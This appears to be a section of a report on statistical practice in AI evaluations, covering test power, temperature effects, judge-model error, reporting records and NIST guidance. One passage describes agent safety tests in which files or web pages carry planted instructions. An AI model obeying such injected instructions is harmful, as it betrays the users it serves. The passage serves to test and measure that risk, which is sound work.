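A null result, where a test finds no significant effect, can rule out only effects large enough for the test to detect. The standard deviation between attempts on Intercode was 4.5 points for Model E with one of the new prompts and 5.5 for Model F with the other. With ten attempts per condition and standard deviations of that size, a difference between two conditions has to be about 6 to 7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. An interaction would have to be 8 to 10 points to be detected as often.

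The prompts may have had effects close to that limit. Model E's average on Intercode fell from 67.5% with the standard prompt to 62.0% and 62.8% with the other two, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. The largest drop for each model, 5.5 points for E and 5.7 for F, is more than two standard errors. One of these drops could be chance, since there were eight comparisons across the models and benchmarks, but the results are poor evidence that the prompt makes no difference. Both models solved about a tenth of the Cybench tasks or fewer, so their scores on that benchmark had little room to fall.

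Seah and colleagues also conclude that ten attempts reduced the uncertainty only slightly more than five did. That can be true when predicting performance on similar tasks, where much of the error comes from the choice of tasks. But when the evaluator compares two settings on the same tasks, going from five attempts to ten still reduces the standard error by 29%.

Faults in the test environment could also have hidden effects. Seah and colleagues identified the virtual machine bugs by searching the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable", which appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A match doesn't prove that the environment caused the failure, since a badly written command can also time out.

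Some faults clearly did matter. The prompt for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another task, the agent's machine couldn't reach a file on the internet that opened normally in a web browser. Both models failed that task in all ten attempts.

A task that always fails for such a reason gives no information about any setting. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, a setting that changes the success rate on the others by 10 points changes the overall rate by only 8. Since Model F ran into more faults than Model E, the faults may also explain part of Model E's lead. Before comparing settings, an evaluator should confirm that each task can be solved in every cell, for example by running a known solution with the tools available there.

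The null results make a large effect on both models unlikely. If losing one of the two code tools had lowered both models' Intercode scores by 20 points, the tests would almost certainly have shown it. They can't rule out a 5-point drop, an effect on only one model, or an effect that appears only at high temperatures. Seah and colleagues list the small number of models and limited statistical power among the exercise's weaknesses.

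### Temperature in the fraud and data-leak tests

The other half of the exercise tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed by refusing. Another 38 were harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction. The other 25 were harmless but vague or risky, such as a request to post a list of messages that included a password.

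Human annotators judged that Model A, a large closed model, passed 33–57% of the tasks, depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed 14–35%. Each figure comes from a single run.

South Korea's institute then tested whether temperature changes these results. It ran Model A at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five repeats at each. Two judge models graded the attempts, and the pass rate did not differ significantly between temperatures under either judge.

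If each repeat covered all 156 tasks, this test could reliably detect a difference of about 5 to 7 points between two temperatures, depending on how much the attempts varied. If scores rose or fell steadily from temperature 0 to 1, the institute could have detected a smaller total change, about 3 to 5 points, by fitting a line through the results at all eleven temperatures.

Errors by the judges reduce this sensitivity. Averaged over languages, the two judges disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% and 28% of the tasks. If a judge reverses the correct verdict 23% of the time, whichever way it should have gone, the measured change is

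measured change = true change × (1 − 2 × 0.23)

so a true fall of 10 points appears as 5.4. The judges were generally more accurate in English than in the other languages, so the loss may be smaller if the temperature test was in English. Having people label a sample of the attempts at temperatures 0 and 1 would show how much the judges missed.

The overall pass rate can also hide a change in behaviour, because a refusal is a pass on a harmful task and a failure on a harmless one. If a higher temperature made the agent refuse 10 percentage points more often on every kind of task, it would pass about 9.3 more of the 93 harmful tasks and 6.3 fewer of the 63 harmless ones. That is a net gain of 3 tasks out of 156, so the overall pass rate would rise by only 1.9 points. Contributors from France's institute warn that an overall pass rate for such a mix is extremely difficult to interpret, and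 recommend looking at each kind of task separately.

The Korean result is reasonable evidence that temperature had no large effect on Model A's overall pass rate with this agent and these simulated tools. It gives no information about Model B, which had lower pass rates, or about an agent with different tools. To test whether temperature's effect depends on the tools, the institute could have run only temperatures 0 and 1, each with two sets of tools. With 13 or 14 repeats of each combination, that would still have taken about 55 runs.

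## Reporting the settings and checking a published score

To repeat the Korean temperature test, another institute would need to know which tools the agent had, what instructions the judge models followed and what happened to attempts that crashed, as well as the pass rates. Readers need the same details to judge whether the result supports the evaluator's claim, even if they never rerun the test.

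### A minimum record

The table shows a minimum record for an invented test of a coding agent, with one reason for each item.

| Item | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and host | Exact version name, developer's own interface | Hosts may serve one model at different precision or with different context limits |
| Dates | 3–5 October 2026 | Hosted models and live websites change |
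| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, no top-k, new seed for each attempt | These settings can change both the average and the spread |
| Reasoning effort | High | More reasoning can raise the score at a higher cost |
| Attempts | 500 tasks, four attempts each, all reported | The number shows how much chance could affect the score |
| Tools | Shell and Python, full descriptions attached, write access to the project folder only | A description can change answers even if the model never calls the tool |
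| Network access | Package sites only | An agent with open access might find the solution online |
| Budgets | 2 million tokens, 60 minutes and 8 GB of memory per attempt | A higher limit can turn a failure into a success |
| Scaffold | Name, code version, compaction off | A new version may cut different parts of the conversation |
| Safeguards | Production classifiers on | The score may describe the model alone or the model with its safeguards |
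| Grader | The projects' own automated tests, version 2.1 | A different grader can score the same answers differently |
| Exclusions | Six attempts crashed and ran again, none dropped | Dropping failures raises the score |
| Uncertainty | 37% ± 3.3 points for tasks of this kind, 95% interval from task averages | A margin for other tasks is wider than one for these tasks only |

Evaluators should write "not adjustable" for a value they can't set and "unknown" for one they can't find out. A reader who sees a blank may assume the default, which can differ between versions. When two models run under different settings, each needs its own record.

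Some questions come up only after publication, so the evaluator should also keep the logs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping everything the model read and wrote, its interactions with the environment and the grader's logs. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run. Without labels, someone who finds twelve logs can't tell whether the evaluator used eleven runs to fix bugs or ran the finished test twelve times and published the best score.

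The network also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences, because a hosting provider's faulty prompt template or compressed weights can weaken a model without causing any error message. The network suggests using only two to five tasks in early experiments, so this check will catch a model that has stopped working properly but will miss a drop of a few points.

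### What current guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published several documents on AI evaluation in 2026, none of them binding. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, which covers how to choose, run and report automated tests. NIST released the initial public draft of AI 800-2 in January and closed the comment period on 31 March. The network's guide, which is also voluntary, still cited the draft in July.

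AI 800-3, a finished report from February 2026 on statistical models for test results, proposes methods but sets no requirements. Two later documents are initial public drafts. AI 200-2 is a framework for organisations that build their own evaluations, and it was open for comments until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The other draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how much AI helps people perform a task, and its comment period runs from November 2026 to 22 February 2027.

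The NIST centre that produced AI 800-2 was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the time. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so readers may find either name on NIST's evaluation work.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft calls for evaluators to document their test settings, analyse uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), a French-language article, adds that the draft covers temperature and reasoning effort, and mentions a limit of 500,000 weighted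 tokens as an example of an agent's budget. The article's headline is wrong that NIST "imposes" standards, because the draft is voluntary.

The draft treats the number of attempts per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated attempts a basic requirement, and they use five per task in their own work. One attempt per task can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks from one that fails a different 30% each time. A company could give the first agent's failed tasks to its staff, but it would never know which of the second agent's results to check.

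A test of reliability needs repeated attempts, but a test of average ability usually gains more from new tasks, so requiring five attempts per task in every evaluation would be a poor rule. Five attempts also provide little information about any single task, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five.

AI 800-3 addresses what the margin of error describes. NIST's *New Report* names the two measures behind DeepSWE-preview's two margins. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions. The usual standard error is appropriate for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

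NIST also analysed 22 language models on three tests with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. HiBayES takes a similar approach. In NIST's analysis, the mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they rely on more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

The method can also show where repeated attempts would help most. In one example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two kinds of question. Their results on word problems about small tables varied less between attempts, but more between questions, than their results on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Extra attempts would therefore reduce the error more on the logic questions, and extra questions would reduce it more on the table problems.

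*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes web search as an experimental factor, is a good example of how to report uncertainty and the method used to calculate it. Each prompt appeared in several conditions and runs, so the analysis gave every prompt its own baseline. The paper reports odds ratios with 95% intervals and names the type of interval. It also lists the main tests it corrected for multiple comparisons and labels the rest exploratory. The correction and labels matter because 20 independent tests of settings that have no effect have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

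The network notes that the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign the code to make their model evaluations reproducible.

### What two releases from 2026 disclose

Developers and testers often publish less than this. Bjarnason and colleagues say that a single run per task is standard practice in research papers, model releases and leaderboards, and find that papers too rarely report how many runs a pass@1 score is based on.

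Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 and ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra disclose different parts of the evaluation record. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's abilities and risks.

| | Opus 5 system card | ARC Prize's results for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Named for Humanity's Last Exam, not specified for ArxivMath | Off by default, with a separate scaffold for running code |
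| Repeated attempts | Four per problem on ArxivMath | One run for each score |
| Other settings | Token limit, grader and compaction given for Humanity's Last Exam | Scaffold and reasoning effort given for each score |
| Can outsiders change the temperature? | No, only the default works | No |

From the number of attempts on ArxivMath, a reader can see that Opus 5's small gain with tools could be due to chance. But another team could not repeat the test with tools, because it would not know which tools to provide. ARC Prize's labels make it easy to compare scores from matching settings, but a reader has to look elsewhere for an estimate of how much the scores vary between runs.

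A record should state the temperature setting even when it is fixed. Otherwise, a reader might compare the score with one from an older model that ran at temperature 0 without noticing that the settings differed.

### Checking a claimed lead of 3 points

Suppose a company announces that its model B beats model A by 3 points on a coding test of 500 tasks, 37% to 34%. The company ran each model once. Both had a shell, but only B had web search. The company doesn't report the temperature.

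The lead is 15 tasks. A reader should first ask about problems that could account for the whole lead, because extra runs under the same settings would not reveal them.

| Question, in order | A troubling answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Were the tasks, grader and exclusions the same? | The company dropped only B's crashed attempts | Could overturn it |
| 2. What did web search contribute? | B found solutions online | Could overturn it |
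| 3. Did the scaffold, effort and limits match? | B had twice as many tokens | Could overturn it |
| 4. What were the temperatures? | A ran at one where it performs badly | Could overturn it |
| 5. Were there other runs of B? | The company published the best of five | Could overturn it |
| 6. How much do the scores vary between runs? | By 1.5 points | Widens its uncertainty |
| 7. Does the claim extend to other tasks? | Yes, to coding in general | Widens its uncertainty |

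Exclusions alone could produce B's whole lead. Suppose both models solved 170 tasks, but the company left out 40 attempts in which B's container crashed. B's score would be 170/460, or 37%, while A's would be 170/500, or 34%.

The logs may show how much search contributed to B's lead. If B used search in only six of the tasks it solved, the search results can account for at most six of the 15 extra tasks, although the tool's description may have affected other attempts. If B used search in 100 of the tasks it solved, the company can only find out how much search helped by running B without it. The company could also keep the tools different and narrow its claim to "B with search beats A without it". That claim would be useful to a customer who can't add search to A, but it wouldn't show that B is the better model.

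The missing temperature matters less if both models have a fixed one. If A's is adjustable, the omission is serious, because temperature can change a score by more than the lead in question. DeepSWE-preview lost 15 points at temperature 0, five times that lead.

Publishing the best of several runs also inflates the score. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of five is about 1.7 points above the model's average, which is more than half of B's lead.

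If the company answers the first five questions satisfactorily, the best estimate of the lead is still 3 points, and only its precision is in doubt. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so the 95% interval is about −1.2 to 7.2 points. Two equally good models would score at least 3 points apart in about 16% of such comparisons. For coding tasks of this kind in general, the interval is slightly wider, about −1.5 to 7.5 points, if mostly the same tasks are difficult for both models.

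A reader who asks for the task-level results and logs may be able to reject the claim without running anything. If they don't rule it out, the smallest test likely to settle it is four new runs of each model on the same 500 tasks. Both models get the shell without web search and use the same scaffold and limits. Each runs at the temperature its developer recommends. The evaluator alternates between the models and reports every run.

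With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the run formula gives 3.9 runs of each model, rounded up to four, to detect a difference of 3 points. The difference between the two averages then has a margin of about 2.1 points. If B leads by 3.2 points, the interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3, and B is better on these tasks without search. If B leads by 0.4 points, the interval runs from −1.7 to 2.5, which rules out a 3-point lead under equal conditions, although B might still be slightly better. A lead of 1.5 points would be inconclusive because the interval would include both 0 and 3.

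The evaluator can't save money by reusing the published runs, because their temperatures are unknown. Measuring how much search adds to B's score would take four more runs of B with search. The eight runs also don't establish whether B is better at coding tasks in general. If B truly led by 3 points on such tasks, the result would be significant only slightly more than half the time, so the evaluator should add new tasks to test that claim.

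### When more runs are worth the cost

Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 attempts, or about 426,000 per attempt. At that rate, one run of 500 tasks takes about 213 million tokens, and the eight runs in the example take 1.7 billion. Those eight runs would cost about $3,400 at an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens. The cost may be higher if the provider charges for the whole conversation again in every round.

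Whether this is worth paying depends on what the evaluator would do with the answer:

value of the test = chance that it changes the decision × loss that the change avoids

Suppose a software company plans to switch from model A to model B at a cost of $40,000, which it would waste if B were no better. If the company believes there is a 30% chance of that, a test that always gave the right answer would be worth 0.3 × $40,000, or $12,000. The real test is sometimes wrong, so it is worth somewhat less, but probably still more than $3,400. If switching only meant changing one line in a settings file, and both models cost the same to use, a wrong choice would do little damage and the company could skip the test.

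In safety tests, a wrong decision can cost much more than extra attempts. At the same assumed price, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 would cost about $770 and, if all of them were harmless, would reduce the upper bound on the rate of harm from about 3% to 0.3%. A company that plans to give the agent access to customers' bank accounts should pay for the extra attempts and use as many different requests as it can.

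Better statistics may also reduce the number of attempts an evaluation needs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) models tasks' success rates with a mixture of beta distributions, which can represent groups of tasks with different typical rates. Estimates from five attempts per task closely followed a reference based on 80, which suggests that five are sometimes enough. But five attempts can't show whether an agent succeeds at a particular task 1% of the time or never. Estimates of results over many attempts therefore depend on the assumed distribution, and an evaluator worried about rare harm shouldn't rely on them alone.

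One run is enough when the difference between scores is much larger than the random error and the settings match. With 500 tasks and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 10-point gap is almost five standard errors. One run is also enough to find out whether the test software works. A single attempt can show that a model can do something, such as break into a test network, if the evaluator checks that the success was genuine, but one failure doesn't show that the model can't do it.

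The network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first. Recording the settings should come before repeating the runs, because it costs almost nothing and another team can add runs later. If the first team didn't record the tools or the temperature, the second will have to start again.
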